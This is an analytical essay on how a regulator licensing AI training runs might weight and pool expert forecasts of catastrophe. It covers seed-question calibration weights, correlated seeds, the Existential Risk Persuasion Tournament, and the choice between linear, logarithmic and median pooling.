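The Classical Model heavily rewards experts for having already seen the answers to seed questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 gets an information score of 0.55. An insider who has already seen a result of about 50 can answer 49, 50 and 51 and score 3.2. If their calibration scores are the same and all the seeds are like this, the insider gets almost six times the weight, even though having seen the results doesn't make them a better judge of catastrophe.

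Excluding the applicant's staff removes the most obvious source of leaked answers, but people change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. The regulator could ask each company's employees only about rivals' models, but experts would then answer different questions, some harder than others, and their information scores would no longer be comparable. It is simpler to use questions whose answers don't exist yet, which is another reason to use tests that the evaluator runs after the panel has answered.

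Experts can also copy their answers from AI forecasting systems. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that these systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised ones. A panelist who copies a system's quantiles at home might therefore earn an excellent score. The regulator would have to test its experts in a supervised room or let everybody use the same tools.

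Seed questions about AI become outdated quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on April 20, when the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. It asked what the longest would be by the end of the year. The median answers were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The question became a different test for anyone who answered in the last three days, because they could look up a minimum that earlier respondents had to estimate.

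A standing panel could address both problems if it got a few new seeds every month, as LEAP's members do, and answered them within a day or two. By the time a company applied for a licence, the regulator would have a record covering many months and wouldn't have to delay the application until seeds resolved.

### When every seed misses together

Suppose a panel answers ten seed questions about next year's models, and then a new training method makes all the models better than anyone expected. An expert with reasonable ranges might find one true value just below her median, five between her median and her 95% quantile, and four above it. That gives T = 14.7 and a calibration score of 0.002, the same as the overconfident Expert B in the earlier example. Her score is this low because the formula assumes the ten results are independent, when a single surprise affected them all.

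The formula does so because its chi-square distribution assumes independent seeds. Calleo works out what happens when they share a cause. Take the position of each true value within the expert's own distribution, converted to a normal scale, and let ρ be the smallest correlation between any two seeds' positions. The effective number of seeds, meaning the number of independent seeds that would carry as much information, is then at most

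N / [1 + 0.271(N − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of seeds asked and 0.271 comes from the 5%, 50% and 95% format. With ρ = 0.25, ten seeds are worth at most 6.2 independent ones, twenty are worth 8.7, and a hundred are worth 13. However many the regulator adds, the effective number stays below 3.684/ρ, or about 15. At ρ = 0.5 the limit is about 7.

Nobody has measured ρ for questions about AI. It could easily be high for a set of benchmark scores, because the same few companies and methods drive all of them.

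Calleo simulated perfectly calibrated experts and counted how many got a calibration score below 0.05, which should happen to about 5% of them. With ten independent seeds, 2.9% did. When the seeds were as strongly dependent as the study allowed, 14% did with ten seeds, 25% with twenty and 68% with a hundred. Adding seeds made the problem worse because the formula assumes they are independent, so it counts a single shared surprise many times. Most real panels use ten to twenty seeds, so the lower figures are the relevant ones, but a regulator that tried to fix unreliable scores by asking a hundred questions about AI progress could reject most of its good experts.

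The shared surprise lowers the scores of uninformed experts most. In a simulation with twenty seeds, 25.5% of calibrated generalists scored below 0.05. Experts with private information about each seed are less affected by the surprise because that information lets them partly anticipate it. A regulator might add epidemiologists and nuclear engineers to its panel in the hope that their errors will have different causes. The test could therefore give these experts almost no weight for reasons unrelated to their calibration.

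Three real studies show how large the loss can be. Many of their seeds were the same quantity in different regions or periods, such as the number of terrorist attacks in 2016 in each of eight regions. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds in a study of political violence carried as much information as about 11 independent seeds, the 18 in a study of terrorism and conflict as much as about 13, and the 20 in a study of oil and economic growth as much as about 11. These estimates depend on how the analyst models the dependence between seeds, and for the first study other reasonable choices give anything from 8 to 15.

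To apply the correction, the analyst divides T by the ratio of actual to effective seeds before looking up the p-value. The usual software has a setting for this. If the ten seeds in the earlier example were equivalent to only five effective seeds, Expert B's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, above the 0.05 cut-off. But B would get only 6% of the weight, and the pooled chance that the model completes more than 60% of the hacking tasks would stay at 34%.

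In Calleo's simulations, too, corrected weights gave pooled forecasts about as accurate as the ordinary ones or slightly worse, because the experts whose ordinary scores were too low were mostly bad anyway. In the political violence study, all 15 experts had scored below 0.001, and the correction brought only one of them close to 0.05. So the correction matters most when a rule excludes experts who miss a cut-off, or when an official publicly announces that an expert failed.

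No formula can fully separate a shared surprise from a shared bias. If every true value is higher than the panel estimated, the world may have taken an unlikely turn, or the whole panel may underestimate AI. The regulator can tell these apart only by repeating the exercise, which a standing panel makes possible. If the true values are higher every year, the panel is probably biased. The regulator can also lower ρ by mixing seeds with different causes, for example a few about model behaviour, a few about break-ins and a few about how quickly companies repair reported faults. However, more varied seeds will include some that are less like the target.

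### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

All this assumes that good judgment on seed questions carries over to questions about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* introduces the largest test so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. From June to October, 169 people forecast the chances of disasters from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, along with many smaller events. Some were experts on these dangers and the others were superforecasters. They worked through four stages, first alone and later in teams, and the organisers rewarded accuracy and written reasons that helped others become more accurate.

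The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The later project that brought worried participants together with 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, was no more successful at narrowing it, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

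A licensing authority with a threshold of 1% would get opposite answers from these two groups, so it would want to know which forecasts better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Weights based on these scores would be nearly equal and would not resolve the disagreement about extinction.

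On AI alone the experts did better, although both groups underestimated progress. The table shows the probability that each gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
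| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes are much closer to one seed question than to four, because one underestimate of how quickly language models would improve explains all four misses. If the outcomes were independent, the probability of all four occurring would be 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts', so the experts should get more than sixty times the credit.

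Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on questions about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Perhaps the experts expected faster progress in every technology, which made their forecasts better for AI but worse for hydrogen. If so, a regulator that uses only AI seeds from a period of rapid progress will give more weight to people who expect rapid progress. Those people may also be the ones who expect disaster, in which case the choice of seeds would partly determine the answer to the target question.

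### Does accuracy carry over to catastrophe?

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates than the least accurate quarter.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because luck has a large effect on 38 scores. Suppose real skill explains only a fifth of the variation in people's scores. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would then appear as 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. Among 169 people, a correlation of up to 0.15 in either direction can easily arise by chance, so the tournament could have missed a true correlation of 0.3. Finding one would show only which view better forecasters hold, not that they are right about 2100.

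The questions themselves give a more basic reason to doubt that the skill transfers. Individual participants, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited both algorithms. Seeds like these mostly reward assuming that nothing unprecedented will happen, so they would give a high weight to the no-change algorithm and to anyone who forecasts the same way. But the target question is whether something unprecedented will happen, and that algorithm would give a probability of zero to any disaster that has never happened before.

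Forecasters' record elsewhere also suggests caution. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often things happened across 12 subject areas, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Good average calibration can therefore hide poor calibration on the questions that matter most. Alexander raises the same issue for machines, which clearly succeed on ordinary questions, though researchers don't yet know how quickly that success declines on unusual ones, such as conditional forecasts. A licensing panel's target question is conditional and also concerns a very rare event.

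The tournament does support a more modest use of seed questions. Members of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Someone who does that badly on questions with known answers probably shouldn't be giving probabilities of extinction either. A regulator could therefore use seeds to screen out very poor judges of uncertainty, and be much more hesitant about giving one good expert five times the weight of another. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between the groups.

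The next large batch of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks, exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, so it will separate the groups better than most of the first 38 questions did. But it is only one question about AI progress, and as with the four benchmarks, whoever expected more progress will score better on it.

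### What the longitudinal panel expects

LEAP has since asked about catastrophe in a way that shows which part of the answer might benefit from seed questions. In May and June 2026, it asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, assuming first slow and then rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the experts' median answers, from the Forecasting Research Institute.

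| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert's overall estimate thus depends partly on how fast she expects AI to advance by 2030, and seed questions about time horizons and test scores are relevant to that. Suppose these were the only two scenarios and an expert accepted the median figures for 2100. Her overall estimate would be 3.6% if she gave rapid progress a 20% chance and 6.8% if she gave it a 60% chance, so better forecasts of progress could change her answer by a factor of about two. They couldn't show whether the 10% in the bottom row should be 1% or 50%, and the tournament's groups differed by a factor of eight in their estimates of extinction risk.

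Optimists and pessimists both wrote that faster progress raises the risk by leaving less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. How governments respond to smaller incidents might be evidence on that question, but benchmark scores are not.

LEAP also asked about one of those lesser disasters, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% that this would happen by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. The question would test how well experts predict real harm instead of AI ability, but a panel may have to wait a long time for the answer. Both experts and superforecasters give the event a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031 if it happens by 2050 at all. For experts, that implies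 roughly a 16% chance that it will have happened by 2031.

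## Calibration weights against equal weights: the measured results

A regulator could avoid writing seed questions by giving every panel member the same weight. Writing them is worthwhile only if calibration weights produce better answers than equal weights on questions that weren't used to set the weights. Nobody has compared the two schemes on a panel about AI catastrophe, so the evidence comes from other fields, and researchers have argued about it since 2008.

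In *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (2008), Cooke and Goossens published the results of 45 panels, nearly all of which had answered seed questions. The database holds about 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts. Nearly three-quarters of the distributions concern volcanoes, dams or nuclear safety, and the rest range from water pollution to banking. Clients commissioned the panels, then reviewed and approved the results.

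Calibration weights did better than equal weights in this comparison, but Cooke and Goossens scored both schemes on the same seeds that had set the weights, which favours calibration weights. The optimised version of the Classical Model has a further advantage, because the analyst has already chosen the cut-off that gives the pool its highest score on those seeds. A fair comparison needs an out-of-sample test, which scores the weights on questions that weren't used to compute them.

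### Leaving out one seed at a time

Clemen tested calibration weights out of sample by removing each seed in a study in turn, computing the weights from the others, and using them to predict the missing seed. The best such test would use the answers to the target questions, but these are rarely available because people usually consult experts about things they can't observe. In his test, calibration weights beat equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he examined. If the two schemes were equally good, a result at least that favourable to calibration weights would occur about one time in five.

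Lin and Cheng extended the test in two papers, which Cooke describes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013). In their 2008 paper, they found that calibration weights performed significantly better than equal weights across 28 studies, but in their 2009 paper they found no significant difference across 40 studies. Some of their figures differ a lot from those in the original studies, so errors in their code may have affected both results.

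Cooke's main objection is that the test is biased against calibration weights, because removing a seed takes weight away from the experts who answered it well. In his example, one expert says a coin has an 80% chance of heads, and another says 20%. Ten tosses give five heads, so both experts have done equally well and get equal weights, and the pool puts the chance of heads at 50%.

Removing one tail leaves five heads and four tails, which gives the first expert four times the weight of the second. The pool's probability of heads becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, leaving only 32% for the removed tail. If a head is removed instead, the pool gives heads only 32%. When each of the ten tosses is removed and predicted in turn, the pool gives the actual results (0.32/0.5)¹⁰, or about 1%, of the probability that equal weights would give. When the weights are calculated from all ten tosses, the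 experts get equal weights, so the two schemes are identical.

The example is somewhat unfair to Clemen because it depends on an exact tie between heads and tails. Averaged over many sets of ten tosses, leaving one out gives the correct average error for weights based on nine. But that guarantee applies when the analyst scores each prediction separately and averages the scores. Clemen gave all the predictions one overall score, so the bias could well have affected his result, though it is unclear by how much.

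The instability behind Cooke's objection also affects the weights themselves. In one study with 23 seed questions, the leading expert had 77% of the weight. Removing one question could reduce that to 41% or raise it to 100%, so a regulator that asked one fewer question might have reached a different decision.

### Splitting the seeds

Cooke answered Clemen with a different test. He took the 13 usable studies that had at least 16 seeds, computed weights from one half of the seeds and scored them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Calibration weights outperformed equal weights in 20 of the 26 runs, which would happen by chance about once in 800 times.

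That figure treats the 26 runs as independent, but the two runs in each study used the same experts. Calibration weights won both runs in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one run in each of the other two. Leaving out the two split studies, chance would produce a result this good about 3% of the time. This is still decent evidence, but much weaker than one in 800 would be.

Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani then tried every possible way to split the seeds into a training set and a test set, with at least one seed in each. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. Calibration weights had the better average ratio in 45 of 62 studies.

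*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) is the most detailed analysis. It covers 33 newer studies, carried out between 2006 and March 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. The calibration-weighted pool beat the equally weighted one in 32 of the 33 studies when both were scored on the same seeds used to set the weights, and its combined score (calibration times information) was typically 3.4 times as high.

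The out-of-sample comparison used about 80% of the seeds to compute weights and the rest to test them. With ten seeds, there are 45 ways to choose eight for training and two for testing. Each study's result was the average combined score for calibration weights across all splits, divided by the same average for equal weights. This ratio was above 1 in 26 of the 33 studies (p = 0.001). It was typically 1.44, so more than half of the apparent advantage in the easier test disappeared. Individual studies ranged from 0.44 to 7.5.

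The choice to train on 80% of the seeds affects the strength of the result. Calibration weights won in more than half of the 33 studies at every training size, but with only 20% to 40% of the seeds, they won 19 or 20, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke have a good reason to prefer 80%, since weights computed from most of the seeds resemble the ones a real study would use. They also combined their results, averaged over all training sizes, with those for 40 of Eggstaff's studies, leaving out duplicates and studies he had divided. Calibration weights won in 54 of the 73 combined studies.

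*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the 80% test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Calibration weights outperformed equal weights in 42 of the studies.

| Out-of-sample test | Studies | Calibration weights ahead | Probability of at least this many wins by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed removed at a time (2008) | 14 | 9 | 21% |
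| Half the seeds predict the other half (2008) | 13 (26 runs) | 20 runs | 0.12% |
| Every possible split (Eggstaff and colleagues) | 62 | 45 | 0.02% |
| 80% of seeds for training (2017) | 33 | 26 | 0.1% |
| 80% of seeds for training (2020) | 49 | 42 | 0.00002% |

These five tests overlap heavily, so they aren't separate confirmations. For example, the last one includes the 33 studies from the row above it. Cooke, who invented the method, also wrote or co-wrote three of the four favourable tests. But the data are public, so anyone can repeat the tests.

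### Why a safety regulator shouldn't rely on the combined score

Calibration weights got the higher combined score because they gave narrower ranges, but equal weights gave ranges that matched the true values somewhat better. That difference matters for a licence. In Colson and Cooke's 80% test, the calibration-weighted pool was twice as informative as the equally weighted one, but its calibration score was only 75% as high. In the larger set of 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with calibration weights and 0.54 with equal weights.

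This isn't true of every dataset. In Cooke's half-split test, calibration weights scored better than equal weights on calibration in 13 runs, worse in 7, and the same in 6. But the newer studies are generally better funded and better documented, so their results should count for more.

A test on two seeds can reward overconfidence. On such a test, a perfectly calibrated pool would have an average calibration score of 0.56. A pool whose 90% ranges contain the true value only 60% of the time, with the misses split evenly between the two ends, would average 0.33. If the second pool is also twice as informative, its combined score is higher, because 2 × 0.33 is more than 0.56, even though true values would fall above its 95% quantile one time in five instead of one in twenty.

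The real pools were not nearly that bad. An average of 0.43 would correspond roughly to 90% ranges that contain the true value about 75% of the time, if every test had used two seeds and the only fault had been that the ranges were too narrow.

Suppose a regulator will refuse a licence if there is more than a 5% chance that the finished model can complete at least 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The equally weighted pool has a 95% quantile of 70%, so the regulator would refuse. The calibration-weighted pool has a narrower range, with a 95% quantile of 55%, so the regulator would approve. Using the calibration-weighted pool avoids a needless refusal if its range is right, but approves a dangerous run if its range is too narrow. The combined score stays the same when the information score doubles and the calibration score halves, but a regulator that fears a disaster more than a delay shouldn't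 accept that trade.

If a pool's ranges are so wide that it always gives terrible outcomes a substantial chance, the regulator will refuse almost every training run. The two weighting schemes also differ much less in calibration than individual experts do. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, the best expert's calibration score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

The difference is also hard to measure. Cooke calculated in 2013 that, with ten seeds per study, it would take 90 studies to distinguish a perfectly calibrated pool from a mildly overconfident one, whose 90% ranges contain 80% of true values. He thinks the calibration of the two schemes usually differs by about this much. A single licensing panel therefore cannot tell from its own ten seeds which scheme is better calibrated.

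Neither scheme has been tested on very rare events. The calibration score counts how many true values fall outside the 5% and 95% quantiles, but doesn't measure how far outside they fall. Even 49 studies can't show whether a pool's estimate of 1 in 10,000 should be 1 in 1,000.

### Better estimates from whole distributions

Cooke and colleagues also tested single best estimates, and the result favours asking experts for full distributions under either weighting scheme. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up. Pooling the experts' full distributions and then taking the median gave a figure close to 200 with either set of weights.

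Across 570 such questions, the median of the equally weighted pool typically had about 32% less error than the simple average of the experts' medians, and the median of the calibration-weighted pool had about 39% less. Most of the improvement came from pooling distributions, which requires no seed questions. Switching from equal to calibration weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

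A larger panel doesn't seem to be a substitute for this. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels with at least ten experts and ten seeds each, 698 experts in all. Averaging the experts' medians gave slightly larger percentage errors in larger panels than in smaller ones, and was barely better than picking one expert at random. This is because a few experts miss by enormous factors, and a larger panel is more likely to include such an answer. Larger panels did tend to have slightly better average calibration.

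Cooke advises looking for better experts rather than bigger crowds, but his most striking comparison supports this less than it seems to. The best-calibrated expert in each panel had an average error of 6.3 times the true value, compared with more than 23,000 times for the average of medians. However, he chose the best expert using the same questions on which he measured the error, and a few huge misses can dominate such an average.

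Agreement between experts was also a poor sign of accuracy. Experts whose ranges contained or missed the true value on the same questions as their colleagues' ranges tended to be better calibrated than their colleagues in panels with good average calibration, but worse in panels with poor average calibration.

### Bolger and Rowe's objections

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, the psychologists Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned whether seed questions measure anything stable enough to justify unequal weights. According to Hanea and colleagues, their main arguments were that lasting differences between experts are very hard to measure, and that a proper test would use the target questions from real applications once their answers were known. Bolger and Rowe recommended instead that experts discuss the question and work towards agreement.

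In a reply with the same title, Cooke (2015) complained that Bolger and Rowe had ignored the extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe answered in a further article, arguing in its title that "only experimental evidence" can settle the matter. The public data are much better evidence than general doubts about human judgment, but splitting the seeds tests only whether performance on some seeds predicts performance on others, not whether the skill carries over to a different type of question.

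Cooke and colleagues later addressed the first objection by testing whether differences between experts are just luck. They randomly exchanged answers among the members of each of their 49 panels, question by question, and repeated this 1,000 times. The scrambled panels should look like the real one unless some experts are consistently better, in which case scrambling mixes their answers with those of worse colleagues and the high scores disappear. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its scrambled versions, while luck would produce only two or three such studies.

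So most panels contain real differences in skill, though Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone may explain the differences in about a fifth of them. This result doesn't refute the idea that equal weights are at least as good as calibration weights, though they argue that it does. Experts can differ in skill while ten questions measure the differences too poorly for the weights to help. The experts also usually answered all the seeds in a single exercise, so the test provides little evidence about whether their skill persists for years or extends to catastrophes.

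Hanea and colleagues take a position between the two sides. Like Bolger and Rowe, they want tests on real target questions. They also want experts to discuss their answers, but oppose pushing the group towards consensus. They consider past performance a useful guide to future performance, and prefer an imperfect test of the weights to none.

Their own data are especially relevant to licensing because they concern probabilities of single events instead of quantities. In a forecasting tournament on world affairs, the researchers grouped the best performers from one year together for the next. This group did better than the others, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the one year with enough data, the researchers also applied Cooke's weights within such a group. The weights improved its accuracy slightly, but again not significantly, even though the researchers computed and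 tested them on the same questions. A regulator should therefore expect less from calibration weights on yes-or-no questions than the results for quantities suggest.

### One expert with all the weight

Optimised weighting often gives nearly all the weight to one or two experts. With item weights, the version analysts use most often, the pool was identical to the best expert in 12 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies. Calleo found the same tendency in 45 studies from the Delft database. The expert who gets the most weight isn't always good. In the study of political violence, one member got 98% of the weight despite a calibration score below 0.001, because everyone else had scored even worse.

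Giving all the weight to one expert can be justified when that expert is outstanding. In the 49 studies, the combined score of calibration weights was typically twice that of equal weights when the best expert received all the weight, and 1.4 times otherwise.

It is hard to identify the right person from so few questions. Cooke and colleagues give the example of a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of the seed questions for training. Across those choices, eight experts received weight in at least one case, and the weight on seven of them ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that out-of-sample tests support the method in general but can't validate the weights in a single study.

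Aspinall's practice of including every expert, instead of optimising the cut-off, may be a good compromise. Calleo simulated panels of eight experts, some of them badly calibrated, who answered 20 seed questions. Optimised weights were about as concentrated as an equal split among 1.2 to 1.4 experts, compared with 2.8 to 4.4 for unoptimised weights. On new questions, unoptimised weights reduced forecasting error by 16–19% relative to equal weights. With optimised weights, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase. Real experts may behave differently from simulated ones.

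### Choosing a scheme for an AI panel

Calibration weights are the better choice for quantities that resemble the seeds, such as next year's number of model thefts or an unreleased model's score on a withheld alignment test. They also need at least one member who is clearly well calibrated. In the 49 studies, their combined score was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times when it was lower. An AI regulator should prefer the unoptimised version and could limit any one member to, say, 40% of the weight.

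Equal weights are better if all the experts score badly, or if the seed questions are so closely related that one surprise determines most of the scores. In the second case, an out-of-sample test can be misleading too, because an expert who happened to expect the surprise will do well on both the training seeds and the test seeds. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds together when splitting them into training and test sets. For an AI panel, that could mean computing weights from questions about model behaviour and testing those weights on questions about security.

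Colson and Cooke suggest analysts could switch to equal weights when calibration weights fail the out-of-sample test in a given study. A regulator that adopts such a rule should check calibration separately as well as the combined score. Ten seed questions are too few to assess calibration separately, but a standing panel that answers five new questions a month would have 60 after a year. The regulator could compute weights from the first year's answers and score them on the second year's, which would come closer to the test Bolger and Rowe want than any split of old seed questions.

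These results don't justify calibration weights for the one-off probability that a training run leads to a million deaths. Cooke and Goossens say the method requires seeds that people judge relevant to the target. Where no such seeds exist, they advise analysts to pursue another goal, such as surveying the range of expert opinion or convening a panel with equal numbers from each interested group and equal weights. The scrambling test does support using seeds to screen out the worst judges, because the lowest scores in real panels were even harder to explain by luck than the highest ones. The regulator would then weight the remaining members equally.

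## Combining probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude

Even if the members' answers get equal weight, the regulator still has to choose a formula for combining them into one number. The choice hardly matters if everyone says between 1% and 3%, but it can determine whether the licence is granted if the answers differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

Suppose five experts put the probability of the defined harm at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The regulator weights the experts equally and refuses a licence if the combined probability is above 2%, a limit it chose on other grounds.

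| Formula | Pooled probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (linear pool) | 12.2% | Refuse |
| Median | 1% | Approve |
| Geometric mean of odds (logarithmic pool) | 1.0% | Approve |
| Maximum | 50% | Refuse |

To get the geometric mean of odds, the analyst averages the experts' log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

Real panels disagree at least this much. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of expert and superforecaster estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million to 37%. The essay *Dissolving AI Risk* combined simulated forecasts of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI using a geometric mean, which gave 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.7%, so a regulator with a 2% limit would approve a training run if it used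 the geometric mean but refuse it if it used the arithmetic mean.

### The linear pool

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if the experts' answers are rival hypotheses. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a case in which one expert has taken everything into account, the others have nothing useful to add, and nobody can tell which expert that is. Each of the five answers then has a one-in-five chance of being right, and the overall probability is 12.2%. If the harm is a million deaths, the expected toll is about 122,000. The logarithmic pool would imply about 10,000, which is far too low if the expert who answered 50% has a one-in-five chance of being right.

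The highest answers dominate this average. The expert who answered 50% contributes 10 of the 12.2 percentage points, and the three lowest answers together contribute about 0.2. On a panel of five with a 2% limit, any member who says more than 10% forces a refusal, even if the other four say zero.

A reader of the blog post objected with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. The average is about 1 in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look like a bargain. Another reader replied with the same numbers in a different case, where ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth says 1 in 10, having looked up the sequence and found it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19. The numbers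 alone don't show whether the high estimate is foolish, as in the lottery, or the only informed one, as with the virus.

### The logarithmic pool

Low answers can also carry information. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed and another under the second, and neither sees anything. Each gives almost no probability to the bed they checked and splits the rest evenly between the other two. The linear pool gives only a 50% chance that the monster is under the third bed, while the logarithmic pool gives about 95%, which is much more sensible.

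Averaging log-odds suits experts whose low probabilities come from investigating the risk. It may suit an engineer who has tested a safeguard. Someone who says 1 in 10,000 because no AI has ever killed a million people hasn't investigated the risk, but the formula gives both estimates the same weight.

A single expert can pull the logarithmic pool arbitrarily close to zero by giving a low enough estimate. If the most optimistic of the five experts says one in a billion instead of 0.01%, the logarithmic pool falls from 1.0% to 0.1%, while the linear pool stays at 12.2%. If four members say 10% and the fifth says 1 in 50,000, the logarithmic pool is 1.9%, which is low enough for the regulator to approve the run.

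A single answer of zero makes the pooled probability zero. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls this the veto effect and presents it as a protection, because any member can rule out an outcome they detest. On a licensing panel, though, a member who answers zero removes the disaster from the calculation without making it any less likely. The analyst can replace zeros with a small minimum, but the choice of minimum affects the result. If the lowest of the five answers were zero, replacing it with one in a million would give a pooled probability of 0.4%, and replacing it with one in a billion would give 0.1%.

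The main theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after the experts' probabilities are combined. Suppose that after the five experts have answered, the developer passes a safety test, and everyone agrees that passing is ten times as likely if the run is harmless as if it will cause the harm. Each expert's odds of harm fall by a factor of ten. If the experts update first and the analyst then averages their probabilities, the average is 2.06% and the regulator refuses. If the analyst instead updates the original average of 12.2%, it falls to 1.37% and the regulator approves. The logarithmic pool gives 0.10% in either order, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity.

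A defender of the linear pool can reply that, if the experts' estimates are treated as rival hypotheses, a passed test also makes the pessimists less likely to be right, so their weights should fall. Pooling first and then updating makes this adjustment automatically. A regulator that uses the linear pool should therefore apply shared evidence to the pooled figure or recalculate the weights.

The logarithmic pool has a worse problem when the analyst divides a harm into parts. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of a disaster through deliberate misuse and 0.05% through loss of control, and another gives 0.05% and 10%. If the two routes are mutually exclusive, both experts put the total risk at 10.05%. Either pool also gives 10.05% if the regulator asks about the total. But if the regulator asks about each route separately, the logarithmic pool gives 0.74% for each, a total of 1.5%, and the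 regulator would approve a run that both experts put at five times the permitted risk.

The linear pool never does this. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) cites a proof that only a weighted arithmetic average can make every event's pooled probability depend solely on the members' probabilities for that event. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that no formula can both add up across routes in this way and give the same result whether the experts update before or after pooling.

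The linear pool goes wrong when the analyst averages probabilities before multiplying them. Suppose two experts agree that two safeguards fail independently, but one puts each failure at 1% and the other at 50%. The average for each safeguard is 25.5%, and multiplying the averages gives a 6.5% chance that both fail. The experts' own figures for both failing are 0.01% and 25%, which average 12.5%. The analyst can avoid this error by carrying each expert's numbers through the whole calculation before pooling, as Murray and colleagues did in their simulations.

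### The median

A panel can use the median without a theory about where the answers come from. Zeros, typing errors and one member's exaggeration barely affect it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median for its expert panel.

The median also ignores how extreme the dissent is. If the two most worried members raised their answers from 10% and 50% to 99%, the median would still be 1%. With an odd number of members, comparing the median with a limit is the same as taking a majority vote on whether the risk is below the limit. A median rule therefore lets three members out of five outvote two who expect a disaster, which a legislature might hesitate to allow.

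On a small panel, the median can also jump when one member changes. If the regulator replaced the expert who said 0.01% with one who said 10%, the median would rise from 1% to 10%, because no expert gave an answer between those two. The linear pool would rise only from 12.2% to 14.2%.

Using the panel's highest estimate makes sense if the regulator believes that any expert might be the only one to have seen a real danger, but this rule gets stricter as the panel grows. If 5% of eligible experts would give an estimate above the limit, a random panel of five has a 23% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of fifty has a 92% chance.

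### Pushing the pool away from 50%

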